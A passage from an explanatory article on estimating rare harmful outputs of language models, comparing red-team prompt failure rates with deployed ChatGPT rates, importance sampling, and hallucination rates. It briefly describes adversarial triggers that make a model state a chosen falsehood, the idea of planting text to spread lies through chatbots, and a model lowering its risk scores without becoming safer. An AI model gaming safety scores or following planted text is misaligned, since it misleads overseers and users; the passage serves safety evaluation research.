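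A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1 in 1,000 could mean anything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The experiments also covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test set, which is far less than a real chatbot's traffic. They were based on the assumption that users would send the same kinds of queries as the testers.

Results on toxicity have been worse. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

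Schwarzer and Niekum explain that a small test set may contain no examples of a rare but risky kind of prompt, so the line fitted to its scores describes only the common kinds. The scores may also follow a curve instead of a straight line. They propose training the model itself so that its worst scores fall closer to the line. This reduced the squared forecast error on toxic prompts by a factor of about 3 for one small model. They recommend further checks on models trained this way, because a model could get lower risk scores without becoming safer.

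Estimating p is also difficult. Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one fixed harmful text, because counting all possible harmful replies takes many samples. Angell and colleagues used fewer samples by applying importance sampling to replies. They altered a model's internal state so that it often replied harmfully, then weighted each harmful reply by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. If a tenth of the altered model's replies are harmful and each has a ratio of 1/1,000, the original model's rate is about 1 in 10,000. They could estimate rates of that size from 500 samples.

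They also found that harmless-looking rewordings can change p by several orders of magnitude. For one question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 was about 5 in a trillion. The worst of 25 rewordings raised it to 1.5 in 1,000. The failure rate for a single prompt is therefore a poor guide to the rate when thousands of people ask the same thing in their own words.

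A developer also has to decide whether it is worse to underestimate a risk and miss a real danger, or to overestimate it and waste safety work. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared estimators on small models and found that the best choice depended on how heavily underestimates were penalised.

### Provoked and ordinary rates in ChatGPT

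Williams and colleagues made the most direct comparison of provoked and ordinary failures, analysing about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. The difficult prompts in the table are real ones that had led earlier models to misbehave. The last column shows what happened after release.

| Policy | Model | Failures on difficult prompts | Failures per 100,000 replies in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 19.0% | 56.0 |
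| Harassment | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Hate | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 2.1% | 17.8 |
| Hate | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 5.7% | 39.0 |

For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the harassment rate was about 330 times as high on difficult prompts as in actual use, and the hate rate was about 150 times as high, so no single factor would convert between the two settings for both categories. The rates in actual use also include people who were trying to provoke abuse, so the rates for everyone else are probably lower.

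The difficult prompts were better at showing whether toxicity was rising or falling. They gave the right direction for both harassment and hate in all three comparisons between successive models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. But across all nine kinds of forbidden content, they were right in only 7 of the 13 cases where the rate in ordinary use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Three of the six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed on any difficult prompt.

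Generating new replies to a representative sample of old conversations correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases, but estimated the rates less accurately. The final forecast for GPT-5.4 Thinking was 36.5 harassing and 25.1 hateful replies per 100,000, but both were more than 1.5 times as common. The data leave out business accounts, conversations with attached files and software that connects directly to the model, where rates may differ.

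### Toxicity and hallucination compared

Williams and colleagues also found that GPT-5.2 Thinking fabricated facts 267.7 times per 100,000 replies, nearly 5 times its rate for harassment and 15 times its rate for hate. The actual rate of fabrication is probably higher, because the model that labelled the replies could count only the fabrications it detected.

A random sample of 10,000 replies would contain about 27 with fabricated facts but only about 2 with hate. Ordinary sampling is therefore enough to study hallucination in general, but studying toxicity in a safety-trained model requires much larger samples or the rare-event methods. A trigger for toxicity is mainly evidence of what an attacker could do.

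Court records and answers to plain factual questions already show that ordinary users will encounter hallucinations without an adversarial trigger. Making Vicuna name Barry Diller as the founder of Apple adds little to that evidence. But it does show that an attacker may be able to choose the falsehood, which an ordinary error rate can't show. That would matter if someone could plant text that made other people's chatbots repeat a particular lie about a company or a person.
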